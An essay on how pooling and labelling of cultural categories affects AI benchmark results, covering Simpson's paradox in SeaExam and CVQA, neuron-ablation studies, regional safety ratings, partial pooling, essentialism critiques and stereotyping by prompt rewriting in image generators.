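SeaExam's subjects are unevenly spread in this way. About half of its Vietnamese questions are on science and mathematics, compared with 28% of the Thai ones. Language and literature, which fall under humanities in the benchmark, make up a third of the Thai questions but only 3% of the Vietnamese. The next table uses real question counts but invented accuracies.

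| Subject | Thai questions | Thai accuracy | Vietnamese questions | Vietnamese accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 593 | 40% | 888 | 45% |
| Humanities | 729 | 80% | 57 | 85% |
| Social sciences | 804 | 60% | 800 | 65% |
| All subjects | 2,126 | 61.3% | 1,745 | 55.5% |

This imaginary model scores 5 points higher in Vietnamese than in Thai in every subject, but its overall Vietnamese score is almost 6 points lower because the Vietnamese set has more questions from the hardest subject. If the evaluator weighted the three subjects equally, the scores would be 60% for Thai and 65% for Vietnamese.

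CVQA could have the same problem, since its mix of subjects can vary between country-language pairs. A model could score higher overall for a country with many questions about landmarks than for one with many questions about food, even if it did worse on both subjects for the first country. Comparing scores subject by subject would reveal this.

Comparisons between two models are safer. If both answer the same questions, each label has the same weight for both, so a model that leads on every label also leads in the pool. But the model that leads in the pool may still be behind on some labels.

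### Looking for culture-sensitive neurons

Pooling can affect more than scores. Zhao and colleagues asked whether vision-language models contain neurons that respond more to one culture than to others. A neuron is a small unit inside a model that produces a number as the model processes an image and a question. Finding culture-sensitive neurons could help developers see where a model stores cultural knowledge and perhaps improve it.

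The study covered three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, using CVQA questions in English only. The questions were sorted into 25 cultural groups and split roughly in half, with 5,178 used to find the neurons and 5,196 to test them.

In the first half, the researchers looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly. They counted a neuron as firing whenever its number was above zero, and calculated how often it fired for each group across all the tokens, or pieces of text and image, that the model processed. They then scored each neuron by the gap between its two highest firing rates:

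margin = highest group's firing rate − runner-up's firing rate

A neuron that fired 30% of the time for Japan, 12% for South Korea and less for every other group would have a margin of 0.18 and belong to Japan. Under this rule, a neuron can belong to only one group. For each group, Zhao and colleagues chose the neurons with the largest margins, up to 1% of the neurons they examined, or about 5,300 of 530,000 in Qwen.

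To test whether these neurons mattered, they switched them off by setting their output to zero, and ran the model on the second half of the questions. If the neurons chosen for Japan had something to do with Japan, switching them off should reduce accuracy on Japanese questions and leave accuracy on the others mostly unchanged. The table shows the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

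| Model | Same culture | Other cultures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.88 |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 | −3.61 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.76 |

Switching off the same share of random neurons in Qwen lowered accuracy by only 0.19 points. Switching off the neurons that fired most often for a culture, chosen without comparing that culture with the runner-up as the margin method does, slightly raised Qwen's accuracy on both the same culture and the others. Another method compared each group's firing rate with the average across all groups. Its results on Qwen were closer to the margin method's, with losses of 4.64 points on the same culture and 1.31 on others, and it did slightly better than the margin method on LLaVA.

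This is good evidence that some neurons in Qwen and Pangea matter more for one group of CVQA questions than for the rest. The evidence for LLaVA is weak. Even in Qwen, a loss of 5.52 points is only about 8 questions in a group of 150, so the model kept most of its ability to answer questions about a culture. The neurons may also respond to something other than culture. If one team of annotators chose many photographs of food, neurons that fire for food could appear to be specific to that team's country.

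### How pooling changes which neurons count

Zhao and colleagues formed three of their 25 groups by merging all six Indian pairs, all four Indonesian pairs and all seven Spanish-speaking pairs. They left the other 22 pairs as they were. The first two pools are based on country and the third on language, but they didn't apply either rule everywhere. The two Ethiopian pairs stayed separate although they share a country, and China-Chinese and Singapore-Chinese stayed separate although they share a language. India-Urdu went into the Indian pool, while Pakistan-Urdu remained its own group.

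The three pools contain 44% of the evaluation questions but are only 3 of the 25 groups. An average that counts every group equally therefore gives Norway as much weight as all of India.

Pooling also changes which neurons pass the test, because the margin depends on which group is the runner-up. The following example with three invented neurons assumes that every question has the same number of tokens. Its pooled rates also use the invented accuracies from earlier, because only correctly answered questions count.

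| Invented neuron | Firing rates | Margin with separate labels | Margin with India pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared across India | 0.28 to 0.30 for the six Indian pairs, 0.10 elsewhere | 0.01 | About 0.19, for India |
| Specific to Tamil | 0.30 for India-Tamil, 0.10 elsewhere | 0.20, for India-Tamil | About 0.03, for India |
| Shared by Urdu speakers | 0.30 for Pakistan-Urdu, 0.29 for India-Urdu, 0.10 elsewhere | 0.01 | About 0.18, for Pakistan-Urdu |

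With separate labels, the neuron shared across India has its second-highest rate, 0.29, on another Indian pair, so its margin is tiny and the method would probably not select it. When the six pairs are pooled, their combined rate is about 0.29 and the next highest is 0.10, for a foreign group. The neuron's behaviour is unchanged, but it is now a strong candidate for an "Indian" neuron.

Pooling has the opposite effect on the Tamil neuron. Tamil accounts for only about a sixth of the correct answers in the Indian pool, so the neuron's high firing rate almost disappears in the average. The result for the Urdu neuron is the most misleading of the three. The neuron responds almost equally in India and Pakistan, but pooling dilutes its Indian responses and makes it look specific to Pakistan. Merging labels in one country can therefore change the results for another.

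Counting only correct answers skews the pool further. With the invented accuracies, Bengali would supply 25% of the correct answers in the Indian pool from about 22% of the questions, and Urdu 11% from about 17%. The neurons chosen for India would over-represent the parts of India on which the model is already most accurate.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen with separate labels for India and the Spanish-speaking countries. Switching off the neurons chosen for each India-language pair changed Qwen's accuracy on that pair by between −3.0 and +4.0 points, where a positive number means that Qwen did better without the neurons that supposedly helped it. Marathi had the largest gain. The researchers' published example of the method, an India-Marathi question about tilgul, is therefore not typical of the Marathi set, because Qwen changed to a wrong answer on it once the chosen neurons were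 switched off.

Mexico lost 6.8 points and Chile 5.1, so some of the Spanish-speaking countries seem to have their own neurons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Indian pairs partly share theirs, which is what the first invented neuron would produce. Chance could also explain the result, because 4 points on the Marathi set is only four questions. To find out, researchers could switch off the neurons chosen for the pooled India and score the six pairs separately. Similar losses in all six would support shared neurons, while a loss in Hindi alone would suggest that "Indian" was the wrong label for them.

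The pooled Spanish-speaking group's neurons were also unusually concentrated in the first few layers of Qwen and Pangea. Zhao and colleagues think these neurons may respond to cues shared by the language or the region. But separate labels for Mexico and Spain would have excluded most neurons that fire equally for both, so pooling may partly explain this pattern.

### Regions that lean on one member

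Some evaluators pool countries into regions. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety checks for text-to-image models miss content that is offensive in only one part of the world. The researchers collected 10,709 image descriptions that look harmless to most outsiders, such as a scene with a string of digits that alludes to a censored political event in East Asia. A language model rated each description for harm from 0 to 10, once with background knowledge of the region and once without.

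The average rating was 7.74 with the regional knowledge and 6.92 without it, a gap of 0.82. For 2,648 descriptions whose harm is obvious anywhere, the gap was −0.02. The results suggest that a safety check without regional knowledge underrates local offences, at least when a language model is the judge.

Jang and colleagues used six regions, each combining several places. They checked five of these regions by comparing the largest part of each with the rest.

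| Region | Gap in the largest part | Gap in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| Middle East | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| South America | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| South Asia | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Europe | 0.56 | 0.51 |

China supplies 71% of the East Asian descriptions, so the region's result mostly reflects China. The Middle East and South America depend even more heavily on one part, while South Asia and Europe look fairly even. This check can't separate a region's smaller members from one another, so Japan and Korea, for instance, could still differ a great deal. Every part had a positive gap, so the main finding doesn't depend on the largest members alone.

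The even result for South Asia is surprising because the region combines India and Bangladesh with Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. Jang and colleagues put Pakistan in the Middle East because they defined that region partly by Islam, but they left Bangladesh and Indonesia, which also have Muslim majorities, in South Asia. They acknowledge that the choice was not neutral. An evaluator who looked up Pakistan's region on a map would wrongly use the South Asia score.

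Pooling the regions further, into West and East, hides almost all the differences between them. The average gap was 0.85 for the West (Europe and North America) and 0.87 for the East (East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East). But Europe had the smallest gap of any region, at 0.55, and North America the largest, at 1.25, so the Western average describes neither. Jang and colleagues rightly treat the similar West and East averages as a lack of evidence for a divide, not as proof that the two are the same.

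### Coarse race categories in a hospital

The best evidence on how much pooling can hide comes from medicine. American hospitals often record patients under broad categories such as "Asian", which covers both Chinese and Indian patients. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) examined about 418,000 emergency department visits at one Boston hospital, where patients could choose a more specific group. They compared four broad categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic or Latino, and White) with 26 narrower ones.

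The researchers tested five patient risk scores on three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. For the three scores built with machine learning, they used four measures of performance, which gave 12 combinations of outcome and measure. For each combination, they calculated the standard deviation of performance across the four broad categories, then the average standard deviation across the narrower groups inside each category.

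Performance varied more within the broad categories than between them in 9 of the 12 combinations, and in some cases more than twice as much. For example, predictions of all three outcomes were significantly less accurate for Brazilian patients, who fall under White in the hospital's data, than for White patients as a whole. The model underestimated Brazilian patients' risk of admission, so it missed more of those who needed a hospital bed.

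Small groups have noisier scores, which could make the variation within categories look too large. Movva and colleagues checked this by shrinking the broad categories to the average size of the narrower groups and repeating the comparison. The variation between broad categories was still smaller than the variation within them. They also found that, for hospital admission and critical outcomes, a group's size was not significantly related to how well the model performed for it. Collecting more records from small groups might therefore not have been enough to close the gaps.

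The study is limited to one hospital, and about 80% of patients gave only a broad category, so the researchers had to treat "White, nothing more specific" as a narrow group of its own. Its numbers can't be carried over to vision-language models, but an evaluator with CVQA scores could use the same method to compare the spread of scores between her pools with the spread inside them. If the spread inside the pools is larger, a table of pooled scores leaves out most of the unfairness she is looking for.

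### When pooling is justified

Pooling categories is easiest to defend when their scores differ no more than they would by chance. The seven Spanish-speaking pairs fail this test for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their scores have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, while chance alone would produce about 2.9 with an average of roughly 290 questions per pair. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because small samples can hide large differences. With 100 questions per label, the margin of error on the difference between two labels is almost 14 points, so two scores can look alike even if the model serves one group much worse.

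A pooled score also makes sense when the claim is about the whole pool. For example, a national regulator might report a single score for India, preferably weighted by population. Evaluators comparing two versions of a model may also want a pooled score, because its smaller margin of error makes a modest overall improvement easier to detect. Neither use supports a claim that the model treats the groups in the pool equally.

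When the labels are small and probably different, evaluators can use a compromise that statisticians call partial pooling. Each label keeps its own score, but the score moves towards the pooled one, and it moves further when the label has fewer questions. In its simplest form,

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × pooled score

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the labels' true accuracies and σ is the sampling error of the label's own score. Suppose the pooled score is 60%, τ is 10 points and the model gets 40% of the Urdu questions right. With 110 questions, σ is about 4.7 points, w is 0.82 and the estimate is 43.6%. With only 25 questions, σ is about 9.8 points, w is 0.51 and the estimate is 49.8%.

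Researchers have improved on this idea for AI evaluation. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that its method is considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately and can give reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *SureMap* (2024) extends the approach to several organisations that test the same model on their own data, so that each can use the others' results to improve its own estimates. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimate each category partly from related categories in a hierarchy.

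These methods still require the evaluator to decide which labels are related. India-Urdu could borrow data from the other Indian pairs or from Pakistan-Urdu, and the two choices might give quite different estimates. The methods also pull unusual scores towards the average, which risks hiding a model's poor performance for one group. In the example with 25 questions, an evaluator would report about 50% for Urdu speakers when the model's true accuracy might be 40%. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review of statistical methods, lists borrowing data without erasing rare groups as an unsolved problem and warns that small groups may suffer harms that random testing rarely detects.

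Whichever method evaluators choose, readers need enough information to undo the pooling. A pooled result should come with:

- the score and number of questions for every member, at least in an appendix, with the lowest score in the main text
- the rule for merging labels, chosen before anyone saw the scores, and any labels that fit the rule but stayed separate
- the weight of each member
- the mix of subjects in each group, or scores by subject, so that readers can check for Simpson's paradox
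- for studies of a model's inner workings, the main result recalculated with separate labels

If one of the pooled categories has too few questions for a meaningful score of its own, evaluators should report the number of questions and make no claim about how well the model serves that group.

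## When a cultural label essentialises a community

A score for "India" that hides a model's trouble with Urdu is misleading, but finer labels and better statistics can improve the score. Some critics of cultural benchmarks also object on moral grounds, even to a label as narrow as India-Marathi. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that common ways of building benchmarks impose "essentialist frameworks" on cultures that are fluid and disputed. This is a serious accusation in the social sciences, but people often make it loosely. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed in 1999 that most people who use the word "essentialism" do so to put down an opponent.

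### What essentialism is

Essentialism means treating a group as if all its members shared fixed traits that make them what they are. Accusing someone of essentialism is a stronger charge than accusing them of simplifying, generalising or stereotyping, and the difference shows in how they react to an exception. At the January festival of Makar Sankranti, many people in Maharashtra exchange tilgul, the sesame sweet in CVQA's India-Marathi set. Suppose Asha, a Marathi speaker, has never done so.

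| | Example | Reaction to Asha |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | An annotator labels tilgul "India-Marathi" and leaves out the festival | Add the missing detail |
| Generalisation | "Most families in Maharashtra give tilgul" | Count her in the minority |
| Stereotype | "She's from Maharashtra, so she'll bring tilgul" | Overlook her habits, or call her an exception |
| Essentialism | "Giving tilgul is part of what makes someone Maharashtrian" | Doubt that she is really Maharashtrian |

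A generalisation is a claim about how common a trait is in a group, so a survey can confirm or refute it. A stereotype may begin as a true generalisation, but people apply it to a person before they know anything else about her. An essentialist also believes that the trait comes from the person's nature.

In *What's wrong with essentialism?*, the political theorist Anne Phillips (2010) separates four things that critics call essentialist:

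- attributing a trait to everyone in a category, as in "Asians are community oriented"
- attributing the trait to the category itself, so that a woman is caring because she is a woman and not because her society expects it of her
- speaking of a collective such as "the working class" as if it were one unified political actor
- policing membership, for example by telling someone that she isn't really working class if she likes opera

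Phillips considers the last of these the most clearly wrong, because it denies people their own account of who they are. The problem with sweeping claims about everyone in a category is partly one of degree, since no one can analyse a society without generalising. She also thinks that acknowledging a difference between groups need not be essentialist.

Phillips's second meaning is probably the most relevant to benchmarks. People can make this error without believing that culture is genetic. Phillips has little objection to the idea of culturally specific ways of mourning the dead. She is more troubled by the claim that "culture x" arranges relations between men and women in one way and "culture y" in another, because culture then becomes a thing that explains what people do. An evaluator makes this mistake by reporting that Indians bring sweets to their hosts and giving "Indian culture" as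 the reason.

Readers may also assume that a label describes a group's essence, even if the evaluator never intended this. Phillips cites studies in which the psychologist Lawrence Hirschfeld found that children as young as four treated skin colour as inherited and fixed at birth, but thought that a person's build or occupation could change. These studies were about race, so they don't show that adults think the same way about a label such as "Japan". But they suggest that readers may not see a category as neutral even when the evaluator defines it neutrally.

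### Three critics of bounded cultures

The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod made one of the best-known arguments against the idea of separate cultures in her 1991 essay *Writing Against Culture*. She called culture "the essential tool for making other" and argued that anthropologists who explain cultural differences also help to create them, by making the separation between groups seem obvious. The essay begins with two groups of scholars who unsettle that separation, feminists and "halfies". Halfies are people of mixed national or cultural identity, like the girl in Berlin who makes manti with her Turkish grandmother.

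Abu-Lughod's remedy was to write about particular people at particular times, including their arguments and changes of mind. This suits an ethnography much better than a benchmark, which needs many comparable items. But her objection to the word "culture" still matters to benchmark makers, because a table with one row per culture gives the impression that the world is already divided into those cultures.

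The philosopher Uma Narayan takes a more moderate position. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, Narayan (1998) compares essentialism about culture with essentialism about gender. Feminists had learned not to treat the problems of privileged Western women as the problems of all women. Some then replaced the category "women" with "Western women" and "Third World women", and treated each as uniform. In *Undoing the 'Package Picture' of Cultures*, she makes the same criticism of categories such as "Indian women" and "Muslim women".

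Her argument is a reason not to expect finer labels to solve the problem. An evaluator who replaces "India" with six country-language pairs can still treat Marathi speakers as if they were all alike. Yet Narayan does not reject every generalisation. In a passage that Phillips quotes, Narayan asks people to examine whether a generalisation is accurate and whether it is politically useful or risky.

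The sociologist Rogers Brubaker's distinction between groups and categories lets evaluators keep the labels without assuming uniformity. *Ethnicity without Groups* (Brubaker, 2002) uses "groupism" for the tendency to treat sharply bounded, internally uniform groups as the basic units of social life and of research. Anyone can create a category, such as everyone whose surname begins with K, but its members may have little in common and no sense of belonging together. Whether they form a group is an empirical question. "India-Urdu" is a category, and an evaluator can calculate a score for it without assuming that Urdu speakers in India form a group.

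### The charge against benchmarks

Critics can put the case that benchmarks essentialise communities as an argument with four premises:

1. A benchmark item credits one answer as right for a labelled group.
2. Crediting one answer treats the group as uniform in that respect.
3. To treat a community as uniform and fixed is to essentialise it.
4. Essentialising a community wrongs or harms its members.

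The argument differs depending on the question. Suppose one item has a photograph of tilgul and the question "What is this dish called?" In another, the photograph shows visitors at the home of an Indian couple with a new baby, and the question is "What gift do people bring?"

#### Does an item credit only one answer?

The premise is true of CVQA's multiple-choice questions, where an answer such as "tilgul" is a claim about the object in the photograph. But an answer to the gift question is a claim about people, and Madhusudan and colleagues found that the answer may be jewellery in North India but clothes in the East or West.

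Whether a question essentialises a community depends largely on its wrong options. If "clothes" is the right answer and the alternatives are a tyre, an umbrella and a lottery ticket, the question accepts one common gift without ruling out others. If "jewellery" is one of the wrong options, a model loses the point for giving the North Indian answer. The dish question can have the same fault, because a Hindi speaker might call much the same sweet *til laddu*.

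Evaluators can avoid this by not listing locally correct answers as wrong options, or by accepting several answers, as an open-ended benchmark such as CulturalVQA can.

#### Does crediting one answer treat the group as uniform?

Calling a dish's name Marathi does not essentialise Marathi speakers. Words work by convention, which requires only that enough speakers understand them. "Tilgul" can therefore be the right Marathi name even if some Marathi speakers have never eaten the sweet.

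The gift question is harder to defend, even if "people bring clothes" is read as a generic, the linguists' term for sentences such as "dogs have four legs", which remain true despite exceptions. Phillips points out that even the most rigid essentialists expect some exceptions to a claim about billions of people, so allowing for exceptions doesn't excuse the claim. The scoring is also stricter than the sentence, because the multiple-choice format gives a model no way to answer that the custom varies by region, and a model that generalised it to all Indians would still get full marks.

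AlKhamissi and colleagues trace the assumption of uniformity to two habits of benchmark makers. They find 16 benchmarks in which a few annotators represent a whole group, and six in which the majority judgement is taken as the correct answer and disagreement is treated as noise. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms, includes explanations that show people reasoning in different ways, but according to AlKhamissi and colleagues, its models were still trained on the most common answers. Evidence of how much people differ within a country suggests that this discards real information.

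#### Is treating a group as uniform enough to essentialise it?

Essentialism requires a trait to be fixed as well as uniform, and the first two premises don't show that it is fixed. An item about gifts could describe what people did in 2024 without implying that they will do the same in 2034, or that someone who brings a different gift is less Indian. The best reply to the charge of essentialism is therefore that a test item by itself is usually a simplification or a generalisation.

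The way people later use a benchmark can still make its questions essentialise a community. Researchers still use CVQA two years after its release, and its correct answers stay the same even if habits change. Zhou and colleagues found that 12% of the papers they surveyed acknowledged the failure to account for change over time as a limitation. An evaluator could also treat a habit as a defining trait, for example by reporting that a model "doesn't understand Indian culture" because it chose jewellery rather than clothes as a gift. The question about gifts would then be open to the charge of essentialism, but it would still be hard to make that charge against a question about the name of a sweet.

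#### Does it wrong or harm anyone?

There is good reason to think essentialist ideas can cause harm when governments act on them. Phillips discusses France's ban on conspicuous religious clothing in state schools, which in practice mainly affected Muslim headscarves. Supporters justified the ban partly by claiming that families and neighbours forced girls to wear them. Several European countries also set higher minimum ages for marriage partners from outside the European Union, saying this would protect young people from forced marriage. Phillips accepts that some girls and young couples are coerced, but she objects to treating entire minorities as coercive and their young women as victims who can't make their own choices.

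A benchmark can do harm without the force of law. A company might train an assistant on the answers it marks correct, and the assistant might then tell a family in Delhi that their gift of jewellery is not the Indian custom. This example is hypothetical, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they examined how people build benchmarks and did not assess the effects on real applications. For the dish item, the most likely harm is a slight to people who use another name for the sweet.

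A person can also be wronged without being worse off. If five university graduates answer for all Marathi speakers, a Marathi-speaking farm labourer might reasonably object that they had no right to speak for her, even if no product ever uses their answers. Narayan criticised privileged women who spoke for all women on the same grounds. The best reply is to attribute the answers only to the people who gave them. Her objection would then be about who was asked, which is easier to put right.

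### A disclaimer about categories

In their study of culture-sensitive neurons, Zhao and colleagues write that readers should take the results as insights into "how models respond to the categories provided by the benchmark", not as "essentializing or stereotyping real-world cultures". They add that grouping country-language pairs doesn't reflect the diversity and fluidity of communities, and that using their methods to make normative claims about communities would be harmful.

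Brubaker's distinction between categories and groups rules out several bad inferences. A neuron that fires mostly for the Japanese questions is not evidence that Japanese people think alike. If switching off the neurons for one country also lowers the model's score for another, that doesn't show that the two peoples are similar. A low score reflects the model and the questions, so it can't justify a judgement about the people.

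Zhao and colleagues present their work as relevant to fairness and hope it will help researchers reduce cultural bias in models. But if the disclaimer limits the results to the benchmark's categories, the results can't support that hope without some evidence linking the categories to people. People who knew each place wrote the questions about it, which provides a modest link. Better performance on their questions is some reason to expect better performance on similar questions from other people there. But then the results are partly about real communities, and the evaluator has to defend using the label to represent them.

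Zhao and colleagues also apply the disclaimer inconsistently. Their abstract refers to questions about "the corresponding cultures", and they interpret one result using real geography. Switching off the neurons for Egypt noticeably affected Qwen's results on Ethiopia's Oromo questions, which they describe as belonging to "another African culture group". Being African is not enough to link two benchmark categories, so this explanation works only if the places, the photographs or the people are actually similar in some way.

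The disclaimer is even more likely to be lost when someone else quotes the results. Zhao and colleagues label most of their groups with three-letter country codes, and use FRA for the France-Breton questions. A journalist who saw a result for FRA might report that researchers had found "French neurons" in a model. The journalist could accurately report only that removing certain neurons affected the model's answers to 203 questions about Breton life, translated into English. The phrase "French neurons" would present a finding about questions on a regional minority as a finding about the French people. Readers who saw only the table or the abstract would miss the disclaimer, because it comes after the paper's conclusion.

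Full category names would prevent part of this mistake. "CVQA France-Breton questions" is clumsy, but anyone who copies it also copies the main qualification. A disclaimer is therefore most useful when researchers include it in the names of their results.

### Are facts about cultures only stereotypes?

Zhou and colleagues also object to datasets that researchers extract from online discussions of culture. These datasets typically contain statements like "in this cultural group, this belief is widely accepted". In 14% of the papers Zhou and colleagues surveyed, researchers acknowledged that they might be collecting stereotypes along with knowledge. Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that systems of this kind "can only learn stereotypes".

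Their argument relies on indexicality, the link between signs and social meanings that makes "pop", for a soft drink, sound Midwestern. The word is a first-order index when it is evidence of where a speaker comes from. Once people notice the pattern and start to talk about it, the word also becomes a higher-order index, and someone can say "pop" to sound Midwestern or joke about people who do. The linguist William Labov used "stereotype" for forms of speech that people openly discuss.

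A program that collects statements about Midwesterners finds only what people have chosen to discuss. According to Zhou and colleagues, these statements therefore show how the writers see Midwesterners, and only incidentally what Midwesterners are like. The writers may be describing their culture shock after a move, for example. Their views can also become outdated. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sports. That image grew out of the city's immigrant, working-class past, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

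The argument about what such datasets leave out is convincing. People rarely post about habits that everyone around them shares, so a dataset built from posts will contain too many contrasts and too few ordinary routines. Having a language model write the facts doesn't avoid the problem if the model learned them from the same discussions.

But the conclusion depends on Labov's special sense of "stereotype", a feature of a group that people openly talk about, which need not be false or harmful. For example, Americans talk about Midwesterners who say "pop", and dialect surveys confirm that the word is common in much of the Midwest. Researchers can test a fact from an online discussion against a survey, recordings or photographs, and if it passes, where it came from no longer matters much. "Can only learn stereotypes" therefore accurately describes how these facts were selected, but it doesn't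 establish whether they are true. Zhou and colleagues say that they are not dismissing the usefulness of these datasets.

The argument also applies to CVQA, though less strongly. Its annotators knew their subjects first-hand, but they had to choose images and questions that counted as cultural. That requirement favours things people already recognise as typical of a place, such as a festival or a famous sweet. INDICA and Dollar Street are less vulnerable, because INDICA also covers subjects such as traffic, and Dollar Street photographs show people's stoves and beds whether or not anyone thinks of them as cultural.

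Even a true fact about a community can also be misapplied when the context changes. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of Asian American high school students who sometimes imitated a foreign accent. A student might use the same accent to communicate with her immigrant parents or to mock someone at school. A dataset entry that linked the accent to only one meaning would sometimes be badly wrong.

### Hidden rewriting in image systems

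The clearest recent evidence of a label leading to stereotypes comes from commercial text-to-image systems. Some of these systems use a language model to expand or translate the user's request before making an image, which is known as prompt revision. Users usually can't switch it off, and the ordinary web version doesn't show them the revised text. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, using the WORLDVIEW benchmark, released in September 2026.

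The researchers, who came from 12 national backgrounds, wrote 280 descriptions of everyday subjects, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas of life. They submitted each description to three image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E-3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen-4. They used each one once in English without a place and then in 31 language-context pairings across 15 languages, for example in Italian with "in Italy" added, which made 8,960 prompts in total.

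One measure, which the researchers call markedness, shows how far adding a place changes the rewritten text:

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity of the two rewritten prompts, with and without the place

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland had the highest, up to 0.47, and contexts in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind. Requests that name no place therefore seem to produce scenes closest to American ones. High markedness isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland should differ from one in Texas.

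A second measure, flattening, is meant to capture whether the rewriting adds the same narrow vocabulary to everything:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of a context's added vocabulary that is distinctive to it. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the context's ten most distinctive words. The researchers also read the 20 most distinctive words for each context. Some of those they considered stereotypical appear below.

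| Context | Distinctive words added by the rewriting |
|---|---|
| Egypt | pyramid, sphinx, pharaonic, hieroglyph |
| Mexico | sombrero, mariachi, cactus, tacos |
| Saudi Arabia | desert, thobe, palm, islamic |
| Finland | snow, pine, northern, birch |
| Switzerland | alps, chalet, chocolate, fondue |

For example, when asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, DALL-E-3 produced a runner by the Nile with pyramids in the background. When asked for an opposition politician in Australia, it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

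#### Which places the systems flattened

WORLDVIEW is good evidence of stereotyping in rewritten prompts, but weak evidence that non-Western places get the narrowest vocabulary. Urman and colleagues emphasise the flattening of non-Western and non-English-speaking contexts in their abstract, but Switzerland and the Nordic countries had the highest flattening scores, up to 0.55 for Finland in Swedish. For these contexts, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest scores, and some Arabic-speaking contexts scored only moderately.

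The ranking also depends on how prevalence and spread are averaged. Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, yet Switzerland and Finland combine a high spread with a low prevalence of 15% to 22%. They chose the ordinary average to penalise such imbalances, but the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two numbers, would penalise them more. One context with a prevalence of 18% and a spread of 90% has an ordinary average of 0.54, while an invented one with 35% and 65% has an average of 0.50, so the first looks more flattened. Their geometric means are 0.40 and 0.48, which reverses the order.

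The measure may also understate stereotypes that several places share. It gives less weight to words that appear in many contexts, and five of the 31 pairings are in Arabic. If a system gave all five the same lanterns and palm trees, the words for them would count as less distinctive of each.

The consequences of flattening can also differ between communities. A Swiss user may find repeated chalets tiresome, while Egyptians who see their country reduced to its ancient monuments find the last two thousand years of their history left out. The flattening score can't measure that difference, and Urman and colleagues deliberately leave it to the communities to decide what a good representation would contain.

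#### Evidence that the rewriting is a cause

Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting or the image model caused the stereotypes by giving both the original and the rewritten prompts from GPT-Image to two open image models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev. They then had a VLM describe the images and compared the words in the descriptions. Average flattening rose from 0.75 with the original prompts to 0.86 with the rewritten ones for SDXL, and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only when the models used the rewritten prompts.

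This is strong evidence that rewriting adds stereotypes, because the image models and settings stayed the same. But the main test covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all with English prompts. India, the only non-Western context, was a partial exception because the image models already produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts. Rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. In an additional test on Switzerland, in three languages, rewriting had an effect beyond that of the language. The researchers haven't yet run the same test for Egypt, Mexico or Saudi Arabia.

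#### What this means for labels

Adding "in Egypt" to a prompt can make an image generator put the pyramids in a picture about sport, as if being Egyptian were the most important thing about any scene in Egypt. This comes close to essentialism, in the sense of treating a trait as part of the category itself, although no person involved needs to believe that it is. The place name can also determine whether the user gets a picture at all. DALL-E-3 refused 72% of the political prompts about China and 66% of those about Taiwan, but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking contexts, while Imagen-4 refused none.

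By contrast, evaluators usually use the label on a benchmark item to group results, and the model may never see it. When Romero and colleagues did tell models which country CVQA's images came from, the scores barely changed. WORLDVIEW therefore doesn't show that benchmark labels cause stereotyping. A benchmark could contribute indirectly if it gave higher scores to recognisably Egyptian pictures and developers trained their systems to score well on it, but Urman and colleagues didn't test this.

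WORLDVIEW also uses its own labels. Much like CVQA, it pairs languages with countries or territories, including French in Cameroon and Russian in Ukraine. It calls these pairings "contexts", partly because the status of Palestine and Taiwan is contested. Without such labels, the researchers couldn't have discovered that snow kept appearing in images of Finland. An auditor can therefore use the same kind of category that an image system stereotypes to detect the stereotype.

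### What goes unseen without labels

The strongest argument for group labels is that neglect is hard to find without them. In the Boston emergency department, for example, researchers could discover that predictions were worse for Brazilian patients only because the hospital had recorded which patients were Brazilian.

The French state generally doesn't collect statistics on race or ethnicity, partly from a belief that citizens should be equal regardless of origin. So researchers who study discrimination there often have to use a cruder label, the country where a person's parents were born. They can learn a good deal about the children of immigrants this way, but much less about their grandchildren, who may face the same prejudice.

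The literary theorist Gayatri Spivak gave this dilemma its best-known name, strategic essentialism. In 1988, she discussed the Subaltern Studies group, historians of India who tried to recover the outlook of rebels from documents written by the people who had suppressed them. To do this, they wrote as if the rebels shared one consciousness. Spivak thought one could use a collective category for a political purpose while continuing to criticise it as a theory. Phillips notes that Spivak later distanced herself from what she saw as misuses of the idea.

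An evaluator could similarly defend "India-Urdu" as a temporary tool for exposing poor service. But Spivak was concerned with people who had been left out of history, whereas an AI company that labels its users may have no mandate from them. The strategy also needs a purpose, so the defence fits a label used to find and fix a gap better than one that stays in a product's settings and determines which pictures a user gets.

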